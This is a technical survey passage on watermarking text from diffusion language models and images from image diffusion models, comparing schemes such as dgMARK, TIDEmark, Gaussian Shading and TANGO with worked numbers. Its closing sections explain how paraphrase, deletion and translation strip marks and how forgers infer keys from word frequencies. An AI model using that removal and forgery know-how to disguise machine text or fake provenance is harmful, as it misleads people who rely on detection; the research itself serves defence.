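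The detector smooths the evidence over neighbouring tokens and weights it according to patterns in a sample of unmarked text. An operator would need a large sample that resembles the text being tested. With 500 sample texts, a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts flagged 0.5%, but with 100 it flagged 13%, and with 50 it flagged 29%. Even with a full sample from Wikipedia, the detector wrongly flagged 6.5% of LLaDA's unmarked answers.

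### Choosing which position to fill next

*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and uses the key to influence the order of writing. A hash assigns each token a 0 or a 1. Tokens assigned 1 match odd positions and tokens assigned 0 match even positions, so half of all tokens match at any position.

In each pass, the model proposes a token for every masked position. The software keeps the most confident proposal among those that match, or the most confident overall if none does. Take the earlier sentence at the point where only "the road" is in place:

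| Position | Proposed word | Confidence | Word's number | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy | 30% | 1 | yes |
| 2 | snow | 60% | 1 | no |
| 3 | blocked | 45% | 1 | yes |
| 6 | last | 50% | 0 | yes |
| 7 | night | 55% | 0 | no |

Ordinary software would fix "snow", but under dgMARK the software fixes "last" and leaves the second position masked. In the next pass, the model might propose "ice" for the second position, which could match. But with "last" in place, "night" becomes nearly certain, and its position will probably remain a mismatch.

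The detector counts matches. In unmarked text, about 50% of positions should match, and the usual z-score measures any surplus. The detector does not need to know the unmasking order.

#### Does the method leave the model's distribution alone?

dgMARK never changes the model's probabilities, but the finished text still favours matching tokens. When the software samples, it draws a new proposal for each masked position in every pass, so a position with a mismatch gets further draws while it waits. Suppose two positions do not affect each other and each has an even chance of a match. Ordinary sampling produces one match on average. Under dgMARK, at least one of the first two proposals matches 75% of the time, and the software keeps a matching one. It then draws the other position again, with an even chance of a match, so the average rises to 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 matches.

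Hong and No acknowledge this indirect effect and do not claim to preserve the distribution of finished texts. They also warn that order would make no difference to a perfectly trained model, which would leave dgMARK without a signal. That would be true if the software chose a position before drawing a token for it, but dgMARK draws the tokens first, and the calculation above yields extra matches even with exact probabilities. When the software samples, better models should therefore weaken the watermark because their predictions are more certain, not just because order matters less.

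The same reasoning explains why larger blocks help. If every position has an even chance of matching, the software has to accept a mismatch only when none of the remaining proposals in the block matches. This happens about once per block regardless of size, so mismatches affect about one position in 8 with blocks of 8, but only one in 32 with blocks of 32. When LLaDA 1.5 always took the most likely token, detection at 1% false positives rose from 74% with blocks of 8 to 87% with blocks of 16 and 92% with blocks of 32. Blocks larger than 32 often made the model stop before 200 tokens.

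#### Looking one step ahead

An early choice can leave the rest of the text with few matches. A stronger version of dgMARK tries each of the k most confident matching proposals. It runs the model again with each token in place, counts how many of the next proposals would match, and keeps the token with the highest count. Plain dgMARK took 16% longer per token than unmarked generation. The stronger version took 2.7 times as long with k = 3 and 3.8 times as long with k = 5, which would cancel much of a diffusion model's speed advantage.

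The main comparison used LLaDA 1.5, news-like prompts and texts of more than 200 tokens. Detection rates are at 1% false positives.

| Method | Perplexity, sampling | Detected | Perplexity, most likely token | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 4.21 | – | 4.03 | – |
| dgMARK | 5.27 | 100% | 4.44 | 92.0% |
| dgMARK, k = 3 | 5.40 | 100% | 4.75 | 99.5% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 6.38 | 98.8% | 5.02 | 97.3% |
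| PatternMark, δ = 3 | 7.69 | 96.0% | 5.86 | 91.6% |

Unlike the Gumbel rule, dgMARK works when the software always takes the most likely token. Its advantage over the green list is partly due to the set-up, because Hong and No made the green-list model write strictly from left to right, which may itself raise perplexity. Detection also varied with the kind of text. With sampling and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 93% of LLaDA 1.5's news-like texts but 73% of its stories.

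When LLaDA chose the most likely token, the watermark lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 79.7% to 78.7% and its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 42.7% to 28.0%. A green list with δ = 3 lowered the HumanEval score much further, to 9.2%. The general-knowledge score was almost unchanged at 64.7%, but those answers were only three tokens long, so the watermark could hardly affect them.

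#### Detection after a shift

Deleting one token swaps the odd and even positions after it, so every later match becomes a mismatch and vice versa. If 80% of tokens matched before and someone deletes a token halfway through, the match rate in the second half falls to 20% and the overall rate to about 50%, the same as in unmarked text. Hong and No solve this with overlapping windows of eight tokens. The detector computes a z-score for each window, squares it and averages the squares, so that unusually few matches count as much as unusually many. If tokens are independent, the average is 1 for unmarked text and about 3.5 for windows with a match rate of either 80% or 20%.

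The experiments hashed each token by whether its number in the vocabulary is odd or even, which anyone could compute. A provider would need a keyed function, but the mark would still have the same secrecy problem as the fixed green list, because each token keeps the same number in every text.

### Second chances through remasking

In dgMARK, a kept token is final. UMR, presented at the 2026 ACL conference, embeds a message through remasking based on regret. It masks a token again when a different choice looks better in hindsight, so the model can try again to place a token that fits the message.

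Redrawing tokens that don't fit the message raises the chance of getting one that does. Suppose half of the acceptable tokens at a position fit the message and all are equally likely. One draw gives a fit 50% of the time. If the software draws again after each misfit, the chance rises to 75% with up to two draws and 87.5% with up to three. As in dgMARK, choosing which draws to keep changes the distribution of the finished text.

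Heavy rewriting removes much of the signal. *DenMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark based on meaning, tests UMR on paraphrased documents. At the strictest threshold, UMR's detector caught 8% to 22% of them, depending on the setting.

### Steering a sum over the whole text

In *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models*, Daniel Zhao (2026), who was not part of the group behind the fixed green list, proposes a mark that belongs to the text as a whole. A sketch is a short list of totals that summarises a long text. The key assigns each token to one of several totals, with a plus or minus sign, and sets a target sign for each total. The software divides the totals by the square root of the text's length and steers them towards their targets.

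For example, a four-token text might have two totals, with targets of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. "Snow" adds 1 to the first total and "ice" subtracts 1. "Road" adds 1 to the second and "street" subtracts 1. The text so far contains "snow" and "road", and two positions are still masked. The model gives "snow" and "ice" 50% each at one position, and "road" 60% and "street" 40% at the other.

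The software first forecasts the finished totals. The fixed tokens contribute 1 and 1, and the masked positions are expected to add 0 and 0.2. Dividing the sums, 1 and 1.2, by √4 gives 0.5 and 0.6. The first total must rise by 0.5 to reach its target of 1, and the second must fall by 1.6 to reach −1. The push on each token is proportional to these distances, so the software favours "street" strongly and "snow" only slightly. At one strength setting, the probability of "street" rises from 40% to 77% and that of "snow" from 50% to 62%.

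If the first total overshot its target, the software would begin to favour "ice". A word can thus be welcome at one point and unwelcome at another, which should make the mark harder to spot than a fixed green list. The detector needs no such forecast. It computes the totals h of the finished text and the score

S = 2⟨u, h⟩ − λ‖h‖²,

where u is the list of target signs, ⟨u, h⟩ is the sum of each total multiplied by its target sign, and ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared totals. The second term penalises totals that grow too large, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example λ is 1. As λ approaches zero, the scheme turns into something close to a fixed green list.

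Zhao proves that a threshold of (2/λ) ln(1/α) keeps the false-positive rate below α. The highest possible score is the number of totals divided by λ, so a 1% rate requires at least ten totals, and the two in the example would never be enough. The guarantee averages over random keys, so an unlucky key could still flag many texts about one subject. Zhao recommends setting the threshold from samples of unmarked text. Zhao also proves a limit on how far a few edits can move the score. The work is presented as preliminary and reports no experiments, so it is not yet known how detectable the mark is at an acceptable level of quality.

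### Marking pairs within a finished block

*TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) marks combinations of tokens, whereas a sum treats each token separately. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" 50% each at one position, and "quick" and "fast" 50% each at another. The key produces a 0 or a 1. For 0, the software writes "big" with "quick" or "large" with "fast", each half the time. For 1, it uses the other two combinations. Each word keeps its 50% probability even when the key is known, but the detector finds a pair that matches the key every time, compared with half the time in unmarked text.

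The method gives each possible pair a random score. It then looks for the joint probabilities that have the highest expected score while leaving each position's probabilities unchanged on average over the keyed values. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. Checking every combination in a block would be impossible, so the software scores only pairs linked in a tree, which keeps the computation proportional to the block's length.

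The software can apply the mark after the model has finished a block. This prevents later revisions from erasing the signal, a problem with models such as DiffusionGemma. But the probabilities recorded during writing may no longer be consistent with one another. If "last" was nearly certain only because "night" was already in place, redrawing both words from the records could produce "last morning". Luxembourg and colleagues note this risk and also test a version that marks tokens as the model fixes them. Using the probabilities from DiffusionGemma's final pass would avoid this problem but leave few alternative tokens for watermarking.

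On LLaDA and a later version, LLaDA 2.1, TIDEmark detected 89% to 99% of news summaries at a 5% false-positive rate, and the summaries' overlap with reference texts changed by at most 0.6 points. For code, the detection rate was 82% to 93%, and similarity to the reference code fell by up to 6.1 points. Most other tests use a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. The experiments vary an extra bias that the software adds after the transport calculation, and the proof that TIDEmark is distortion-free does not cover that bias.

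### Several bits in the same tokens

A multi-bit watermark carries a message. Eight bits can distinguish 256 models or versions, and 20 bits can distinguish about a million accounts. The simplest design gives each bit its own segment of the text. The software favours one half of the vocabulary to write a 1 and the other half to write a 0, and the decoder reads each bit by checking which half appears more often in that segment.

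With eight bits and 200 tokens, each bit has 25 tokens. If 70% of tokens fall in the favoured half, the majority vote is wrong about 2% of the time, and roughly one message in eight contains an error. Some bits are also less reliable than others. A segment full of names and dates leaves no choice of tokens, so reading its bit is no better than guessing, and deleting a paragraph can remove a bit.

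Huang and Wan (2026), in *From TDMA to CDMA*, compare this layout to time-division radio, in which callers take turns on a channel. Their scheme, CDMArk, follows code-division radio, in which all callers transmit at once and the receiver separates them by their codes. Each bit is spread over all the tokens. Here is the principle with two bits and four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
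|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the first bit | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Code for the second bit | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum for the message "1, 0" | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The software keeps the signs of a bit's code if the bit is 1 and reverses them if it is 0, then adds the two resulting rows. It favours one half of the vocabulary where the sum is positive and has no preference where it is zero. To read the first bit, the decoder multiplies each token's value by the first code and adds the results, which gives 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The total is positive, so the bit is 1. For the second bit it gets 0 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −4, which means 0. Multiplying by one code and adding the results cancels the other code's contribution. Real tokens give noisy values, so the decoder needs many more tokens than in this example.

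In an idealised calculation, both layouts give each bit the same average strength for the same total push on the text, so spreading the bits does not strengthen the signal. Its advantage is that a passage that leaves the model no choice of words weakens all eight bits slightly instead of wiping out one. Huang and Wan report a better balance between detectability and visible effect on the text than earlier schemes achieved. With either layout, a plain majority or sign test yields some message even from unmarked text, so a provider also needs to test whether a signal is present.

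### Which schemes need a diffusion model?

Position-based random numbers work on any model that draws tokens at random. They would cause fewer problems in an autoregressive model, which draws each token once and so never reuses the same numbers in a later pass. Code division also works in principle with any model, because it concerns how the bits share the tokens, not how the model fills them in. Correlated numbers would work on an autoregressive model too, but Li and He's reason for using them would not apply, because such a model does not refine neighbouring tokens together.

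dgMARK and UMR depend most on diffusion. An autoregressive model fills one position at a time, so it has no order to choose, and it cannot redraw an old token without revisiting everything after it. The global sketch depends partly on diffusion. An autoregressive model could steer the running totals of what it has written, and the same detector would work, but it has no ready forecast of the tokens still to come. TIDEmark likewise uses the probabilities that a diffusion model provides for many positions at once.

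A model such as DiffusionGemma can write in either mode, so a provider that relied on dgMARK would need another way to mark the autoregressive answers. The provider could bias the tokens towards the same odd-and-even pattern and keep the detector, but that would change the probabilities that dgMARK was designed to leave unchanged.

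## What can text watermarking learn from image diffusion?

The best-known watermarks for image diffusion models hide the mark in the random noise that the model turns into a picture. This doesn't work for masked language models, which start from a row of identical masks. Other parts of image watermarking are more useful for text, especially the error-correcting codes that keep a mark readable after heavy damage. A newer family of text models does start from noise, so hiding the mark there might work, but nobody appears to have published an attempt.

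### From noise to picture and back

Image models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. The latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The software first fills the latent with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A neural network then estimates the noise in the latent, and the software removes some of it. After about 50 such steps, a second network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels.

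At each step, the latent is a mixture of a clean latent x₀ and noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t is close to 0 at the start and close to 1 at the end. Suppose that one number in the latent is 1.1, that the two weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and that the network estimates the noise at 1.0. The clean value must then be (1.1 − 0.8 × 1.0) / 0.6 = 0.5. For the next step the weights might be 0.8 and 0.6, so the software computes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. This sampling method, known as DDIM, uses no new random numbers after the start. The prompt and the starting noise therefore determine the whole picture.

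Inversion runs these steps backwards to estimate the starting noise. In the example, it should go from 1.0 back to 1.1. It can't recover this value exactly, because the network now has only the cleaner latent as input and may estimate the noise at 0.9 instead of 1.0. The result is then 1.065, which is still close. *ShapeMark* (2026), an image watermark built on the same technique, relies on inversion usually being accurate enough to check a mark. This works even without the prompt, which a detector normally lacks.

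### Tree-Ring

In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the green-list watermark, put a pattern in the starting noise and used inversion to detect it. They put the pattern in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes an array as a sum of waves. The software replaces the values for the longest waves with concentric rings, each with a constant value, and then generates the picture as usual. The detector inverts the picture, computes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and measures how close it is to the rings. The rings help the watermark survive rotation, because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after a rotation.

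On Stable Diffusion 2, the detector caught all the unedited watermarked pictures at a 1% false positive rate. It caught an average of 69% across unedited pictures and six kinds of edit, such as cropping and compression, compared with 45% for the best older method in the test.

Tree-Ring's reported resistance to rotation did not replicate. Wen and colleagues reported an AUC (the chance that a watermarked picture scores higher than an unmarked one) of 0.935 after a 75-degree rotation. A reimplementation in *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reached only 0.463, no better than guessing, although it reproduced the results for unedited pictures. Tree-Ring also supports few distinguishable keys, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), so it can't give every account its own mark.

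### Gaussian Shading

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) embeds a 256-bit message. It makes 64 copies of each bit, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent, and encrypts them all so that they look like coin tosses. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number in the starting noise, and an ordinary random draw sets the number's size, so the noise as a whole still follows the Gaussian distribution.

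To read the message, the detector inverts the picture, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. The repetition makes up for poor inversion. If only 60% of the signs are right and the errors are independent, the vote still gets each bit right about 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues set the false-positive rate at one in a million and applied nine kinds of edit to watermarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, their detector found the watermark in 99.7% of the edited pictures, compared with 89.4% for Tree-Ring. In a test with a million possible accounts, their method identified the right account almost every time for seven of the nine edits.

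*Gaussian Shading* describes its method as "performance-lossless", but its proof assumes that the encrypted bits are freshly random for each picture. If a provider reuses a key and message, every picture starts from noise with the same pattern of signs, and the pictures become more alike. The Gumbel rule has the same weakness when its random numbers depend only on a token's position. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) adds a pseudorandom code that carries a 32-bit seed, which would allow the pattern to vary between pictures.

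### Pseudorandom codes

A pseudorandom code produces a different pattern each time, but the same key can be used to recognise all of them. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced these codes mainly for watermarking text. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. A pseudorandom code hides this structure from anyone without the key, so its codewords look like random strings.

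In Christ and Gunn's version, the secret key is a long list of small groups of positions, for example three positions per group. The codeword is a sequence of plus and minus signs. Each sign looks random on its own, but the product of the signs in each group is usually positive. The detector multiplies the signs in each group and counts the positive products, which would make up about 50% of the total if the signs were random.

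If a share e of the signs is wrong and the errors are independent, a product is positive with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)³) / 2.

Detection works well until too many signs are wrong, then fails quickly. If 20% are wrong, the probability of a positive product is 60.8%. On average, 10,000 independent groups would then produce 6,080 positive products instead of 5,000, a surplus of more than 21 standard deviations. If 40% are wrong, the probability is only 50.4%, and the surplus of 40 is less than one standard deviation.

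In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) use a new codeword of this kind for each picture to choose the signs of the starting noise. They compared their method with others on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the table, FID measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a large set of unmarked ones, so lower is better. Variety is the average visual difference between pictures made from the same prompt.

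| Method | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 63.5 | 0.757 |
| Tree-Ring | 68.7 | 0.741 |
| Gaussian Shading | 69.9 | 0.650 |
| Stable Signature | 70.1 | 0.731 |
| Pseudorandom code | 63.7 | 0.759 |

They also trained a neural network to recognise each watermark without the key, using 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It learned to recognise all the other watermarks perfectly but did no better than chance on the pseudorandom code. The pseudorandom code can carry 512 bits that survive common edits, or about 2,500 bits in unedited pictures. Strong JPEG compression, which visibly blurred the pictures, lowered its detection rate from 100% to 94%.

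Gunn and colleagues warn that their settings are too small for the mathematical proof of secrecy to apply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, that the secrecy and robustness of these codes are weaker at practical sizes than the theory predicts. They still consider the image version workable, but with weaker guarantees of secrecy.

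### A mark in the decoder

Stable Signature, the remaining method in the table, changes the image model's decoder rather than the starting noise. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, first trained a network to read 48 hidden bits from a picture. They then adjusted the decoder's weights until every picture it produced contained a chosen 48-bit message, which took about a minute on one graphics chip. Detection needs only the reading network, not inversion. Requiring at least 41 of the 48 bits to match keeps the chance of a false positive below one in a million.

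The detector caught 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false-positive rate of one in a billion. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it caught only about half of the edited pictures. The two groups used different edits and false-positive rates, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A provider can publish a model with this kind of mark built in, whereas users of a public model can leave out a watermark that depends on separate software. Masked text models have no direct equivalent because they have no decoder that turns a finished latent into an output. The closest counterpart is GaussMark, which places a mark in a language model's weights.

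### Why the starting noise doesn't transfer

Gloaguen and colleagues argue that all watermarks applied during image diffusion work in a continuous space and are therefore "fundamentally inapplicable" to discrete text diffusion. The evidence supports this claim for marks in the starting noise of a masked model.

The most basic obstacle is that a masked model has no starting noise. Stable Diffusion starts with 16,384 random numbers, and a key can set the sign of each. LLaDA starts with the same masks every time, so there is nothing for a key to set. Its randomness comes later, when the software draws tokens.

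Those later random numbers are also hard to recover. A small change in an image model's starting noise usually changes the picture slightly, so inversion can work back from the picture to the noise. When software draws a token, however, a wide range of random numbers gives the same result. If "grey" had a probability of 50%, its appearance rules out half of the possible random numbers, which is one bit of information. If "hill" had a probability of 99%, its appearance provides about 0.014 bits. No inversion method can recover more than this from the token.

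*DICE* (2024), a method for editing the output of discrete diffusion models, offers a form of inversion. It records random numbers that could have produced the output, though not necessarily the ones that did. These are enough to recreate and edit the output, but a watermark detector needs evidence of the original numbers.

Edits are also a problem for text watermarks, because deleting one word misaligns all the later ones with a position-based key. Cropping an image also shifts its contents, but the repeated and low-frequency patterns in image watermarks can tolerate some shifting. Text does have the advantage that copying and pasting leaves every token intact, whereas compressing an image slightly changes nearly all its pixel values.

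### What carries over

Gloaguen and colleagues' judgement is too broad if it also covers the principles behind image watermarks. The simplest principle is to use the key to choose the model's random numbers. A masked text model uses random numbers throughout generation, so the key can control those instead of the starting noise, as *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* does with the Gumbel rule. The detector can recompute the keyed numbers, so it doesn't need inversion.

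Text watermarks can also spread the mark over the whole output, as Gaussian Shading does for images by repeating each bit across the latent. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) steers the image at each diffusion step toward a higher score from a watermark detector. The sums in Zhao's text sketch apply the same principle to forecasts of the masked tokens instead of a partly finished picture.

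Error-correcting codes are the most promising and least tested of the three ideas. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) explains why the same code can work for both pictures and text. A generative model turns random numbers into an output from which a detector can partly recover them. The model therefore resembles a noisy communication channel, and an error-correcting code helps a receiver recover a message despite the noise.

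For text, Christ and Gunn use the text itself as the estimate of the random numbers. Suppose that each token is a single bit, and that the model gives 1 a probability p of at most one half. One suitable rule works like this:

- If the codeword has a 0 at this position, the software writes 0.
- If the codeword has a 1, the software writes 1 with probability 2p and 0 otherwise.

Half of the codeword's bits are 1, so the software writes 1 with probability p, the same probability the model assigns. The text agrees with the codeword with probability ½ + p, which is 100% when both values are equally likely but only 60% when p is 10%.

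At 60% agreement, 40% of the signs are wrong, which was the failing case in the earlier example. To catch half of such texts at a 1% false positive rate, the detector would need about 85,000 groups. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, there are slightly fewer groups than bits in the text, so the text would have to be more than 85,000 bits long. A detector that knew the exact pattern would need only about 140 bits, because it could compare the pattern with the text directly. This detector can't do that because every text has a different, secret pattern.

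Real text has the same problem. Wang and colleagues built what they believe is the first working version for a large language model and found that, at reasonable text quality, the tokens had too little entropy for the original detector to find the mark. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses this weakness. Christ and Gunn prove that their codes can survive a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions, and *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for codes that withstand a small number of edits by someone who knows the key. Both papers describe the text watermark for autoregressive models.

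These codes could suit diffusion models better than a context hash does, because the software can prepare the codeword before it writes anything and the model can then fill positions in any order. Remasking would be harder to handle. If the software reused the same codeword in every pass, a rejected token would tend to come back, as it does with the position-based Gumbel rule. If it used a new codeword in each pass, the finished text would mix pieces of several codewords, and most groups would no longer fit together. These are inferences from the design of the codes, and an experiment on LLaDA could test them.

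*STEAD* (2026) provides some evidence that error-correcting codes work with discrete diffusion. It hides secret messages in text from a diffusion language model, then recovers them after edits using a repetition code and a search of neighbouring positions. Hiding a message differs from watermarking all of a provider's output, because the sender can pick a prompt that leaves the model many possible wordings.

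### Text models that start with random tokens

DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, so a key could choose them. Each of the 256 positions holds one of 262,000 possible tokens, or about 18 bits. The total is roughly 4,600 bits, which is more than enough for a message.

But recovering those bits from the finished text looks hopeless. The model's task is to replace the random tokens with sensible ones, and the software puts new random tokens in the unsettled positions after every pass. A starting token may influence the text slightly, but unlike the noise in an image model, it does not follow a smooth path to the final output. Raban and colleagues outline a method that allows for starting with corrupted tokens, but it still places the watermark in the tokens the model chooses later.

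A provider could use the key to set every random number used in generation, including those that choose the starting tokens. Someone with the key, the model and the prompt could then generate the text again and check for an exact match. This would work like a log of outputs that the provider can recreate when needed. The check would fail after a small edit, and a detector usually doesn't have the prompt.

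### Text models that work in a continuous space

Continuous text models, which turn Gaussian noise into vectors that stand for tokens, are a better candidate. *ELF* (2026) starts from Gaussian noise and refines the vectors step by step. *LangFlow* (2026) can do this without adding new random numbers along the way, as DDIM does for images. Gunn and colleagues write that extending their watermark to generators of this general type requires only a suitable way to recover the noise.

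A detector for such a model would turn the finished text back into vectors, run the model backwards and compare the signs of the recovered noise with the key. The first step can be done in the general framework of *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), where each text has a vector form that converts back to exactly the same text, but the model may have ended at slightly different vectors. *Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) maps the vectors to tokens in one final step, which discards these differences, and running the model backwards might require them.

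*ConvergeFlow* (2026) guides the vectors all the way to the ones that represent real tokens, so the detector would start from nearly the right place. But this may not help if many different starting points lead to almost the same vector, because the path back from that vector is then very sensitive to small errors.

Entropy also limits how much a text can reveal about its starting noise, even with perfect inversion. If the sampler adds no new randomness, each starting noise leads to one text, and the probability of a text is the probability of drawing noise that leads to it. A text with a probability of one in a thousand therefore reveals about 10 bits about the noise. If nearly all starting noise leads to the same short answer, that answer reveals almost nothing. A watermark in the starting noise of a continuous model would therefore be hard to detect in exact facts and code, as other text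 watermarks are.

Within that limit, even poor inversion might be enough for a yes-or-no mark. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the model uses 512 numbers for each, giving 102,400 signs. If the detector recovered 51% of the signs correctly, the result would be 6.4 standard deviations above chance, provided the errors were independent. This works only with a known, fixed pattern like that of Gaussian Shading, and using one would make a provider's texts more alike. A pseudorandom code with groups of three would show no detectable signal at 51%.

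As a simple early test, researchers could generate texts from known noise, invert them without the prompt and count how many signs they recover, first from intact texts and then from texts with one word deleted. For now, work on text continues to mark tokens rather than noise. The method that Luxembourg and colleagues published in November 2026, for example, marks blocks of tokens.

### Removal and forgery of image marks

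Noise-based image marks are also a warning, because researchers have removed and forged them, in some cases without the provider's key. *Hidden in the Noise* links these attacks partly to Tree-Ring's unusual starting noise, which leaves a systematic trace across many pictures. Gaussian Shading avoids that distortion, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is also vulnerable to forgery. Research on forgery continues, for example in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026).

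Part of the risk comes from inversion, because anyone with the model can estimate the noise behind a picture. Yang and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep the model's weights private. A continuous text model with a mark in its starting noise would need the same protection, so its developer could not publish the weights as Google did for DiffusionGemma.

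## Do the marks survive editing, and can they be forged?

Most watermarks for diffusion models survive light editing, but a thorough paraphrase usually removes them. The marks that survive editing best tend to be the easiest to forge. With a fixed green list, changing a word removes only that word's evidence, but a forger can infer the list from word frequencies in the provider's output. When a mark depends on neighbouring tokens, its key is harder to infer, but changing either token of a pair destroys the evidence from that pair.

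### How much of the score remains

Arabi and colleagues prove a formula for the effect of random edits. Suppose that someone replaces each token with probability ρ, and that each of the detector's checks reads r tokens. The expected z-score after editing is then the original one multiplied by

(1 − ρ)^r.

A check still provides evidence only if all r of its tokens are untouched. Otherwise it succeeds no more often than chance. The proof covers their own scheme, TANGO, but the same reasoning applies roughly to other marks. With 30% of tokens replaced, the z-score of 11.4 from the earlier example of 200 tokens would change as follows:

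| Tokens per check | Example | Share of the score left | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed green list | 0.70 | 8.0 |
| 2 | One neighbour as context | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| 5 | Four preceding tokens as context | 0.17 | 1.9 |

The threshold for 1% false positives is a z-score of about 2.3, so the detector would still catch nearly all texts if each check involved two tokens, but would miss most of them if each involved five.

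The formula assumes that nobody adds or removes tokens and that each replacement has a random colour. Synonyms can do less damage than the formula predicts if the scheme tends to give them the same colour. Deletions can do more, because the detector expects to find certain tokens a fixed distance apart and deletions also change that distance. When Arabi and colleagues deleted 30% of the words, the detector identified 92% of the texts with two tokens per check and 12% with five. Each figure comes from only 24 texts, but detection clearly falls as the number of tokens per check rises.

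### TANGO

TANGO, published in September 2026, keeps the number of tokens per check at two. It works with three colours instead of green and red:

1. Before any text exists, the software takes the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It sorts the vocabulary along a direction chosen by the key and cuts the sorted list into three equal classes, with colours 0, 1 and 2. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get the same colour.
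2. To fill a position, the software looks at the token two places to the left. If that is still masked, it looks two places to the right.
3. It adds 5 to the logits of every token whose colour completes the pair, which means that the two colours must add up to 0 or 3. Colour 0 therefore goes with 0, and 1 goes with 2.
4. If both of those positions are still masked, it adds no bias.

In "Heavy snow blocked the road last night", suppose "road" is already in place and has colour 1. The software then favours words of colour 2 at the last position, where "night" will go.

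The detector counts the pairs that fit. A text of 128 tokens has 126 pairs, of which 42 should fit by chance, with a standard deviation of 5.3. If 80 fit, the z-score is 7.2. On LLaDA, the software steered about 76% of pairs. It missed some because, when a token had neighbours on both sides, it steered the token to fit only the left one. Pairing adjacent tokens would have been simpler, but their colours are more strongly correlated in ordinary text, which makes the chance rate less predictable.

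Arabi and colleagues tested 200 texts from LLaDA and 100 from Dream, each with up to 128 tokens. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Edit | TANGO, LLaDA | Fixed green list, LLaDA | TANGO, Dream | Fixed green list, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of words deleted | 68% | 96% | 73% | 98% |
| 30% replaced by synonyms | 92% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
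| 20% random words added | 91% | 98% | 97% | 98% |

TANGO raised perplexity on LLaDA from 4.2 to 7.2, close to the fixed green list's 7.6, so its secrecy does not make the writing worse than the fixed green list does. On Dream, 31% of TANGO's texts were repetitive, half the share for the fixed green list but still above the 20% for unmarked text. Raising the bias to 8 increased detection after deletion on LLaDA to 93%, but also raised perplexity to 13.5.

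Translation into Chinese and back did much more damage. Even with a bias of 8, TANGO's detection rate fell from 100% to 34%, while the fixed green list's was still 61%. Translation changes word order, which separates TANGO's pairs but does not affect the fixed green list's count of single words.

A provider would also have to set the threshold for each model from samples of unmarked text. For Dream, human-written text had an average z-score of 1.07 instead of 0, and three of 300 such texts scored above 4. The usual calculation predicts about three in 100,000.

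### Forging TANGO and the fixed green list

TANGO hides its key by favouring a different colour from one position to the next. Over many positions it favours each colour about equally, so no word becomes much more common than it would be without the watermark. Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected word frequencies do not change if the model's probability is evenly spread over the three colours and the favoured colour is random at each position. Ordinary English only approximates that even spread, with the three colours holding 32%, 29% and 39% of the tokens under the tested key.

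In the experiments, forgeries based on word frequencies learned from 200 marked texts always passed the fixed green list's detector but never passed TANGO's. Those 200 texts contain only about 26,000 tokens, which a regular chatbot user could easily collect.

Forgers who know how TANGO works can study pairs of words instead. At a moderate strength, 4% of their forgeries passed TANGO's detector, compared with 51% for the fixed green list. At twice that strength, the figures were 55% and 98%. The stronger forgeries against TANGO were less fluent, with a perplexity of 21.1 under GPT-2, compared with 13.1 for unmarked text. In a cruder test that ignored fluency, success against TANGO rose from 12% with 25 marked texts to 74% with 200, so a forger with more texts would probably do better. TANGO is harder to forge than the fixed green list, but a provider could not treat a match as proof that a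 text was not forged.

In a small test, edits guided by a leaked key weakened the mark no more than random edits did. The editor could choose which words to change but not what to replace them with, so the result is weak evidence about what a more capable opponent could do.

Arabi and colleagues recommend changing the key regularly to limit how much text a forger can collect under any one key. The provider then has to test each text against every key still in use. Phan and colleagues note that old texts can be checked only if the provider keeps the old keys, and that accepting more keys can cause more false detections. With 12 independent keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, about 11% of unmarked texts would match at least one key. To reduce that rate, the provider would need a stricter threshold for each key and would then miss more marked texts.

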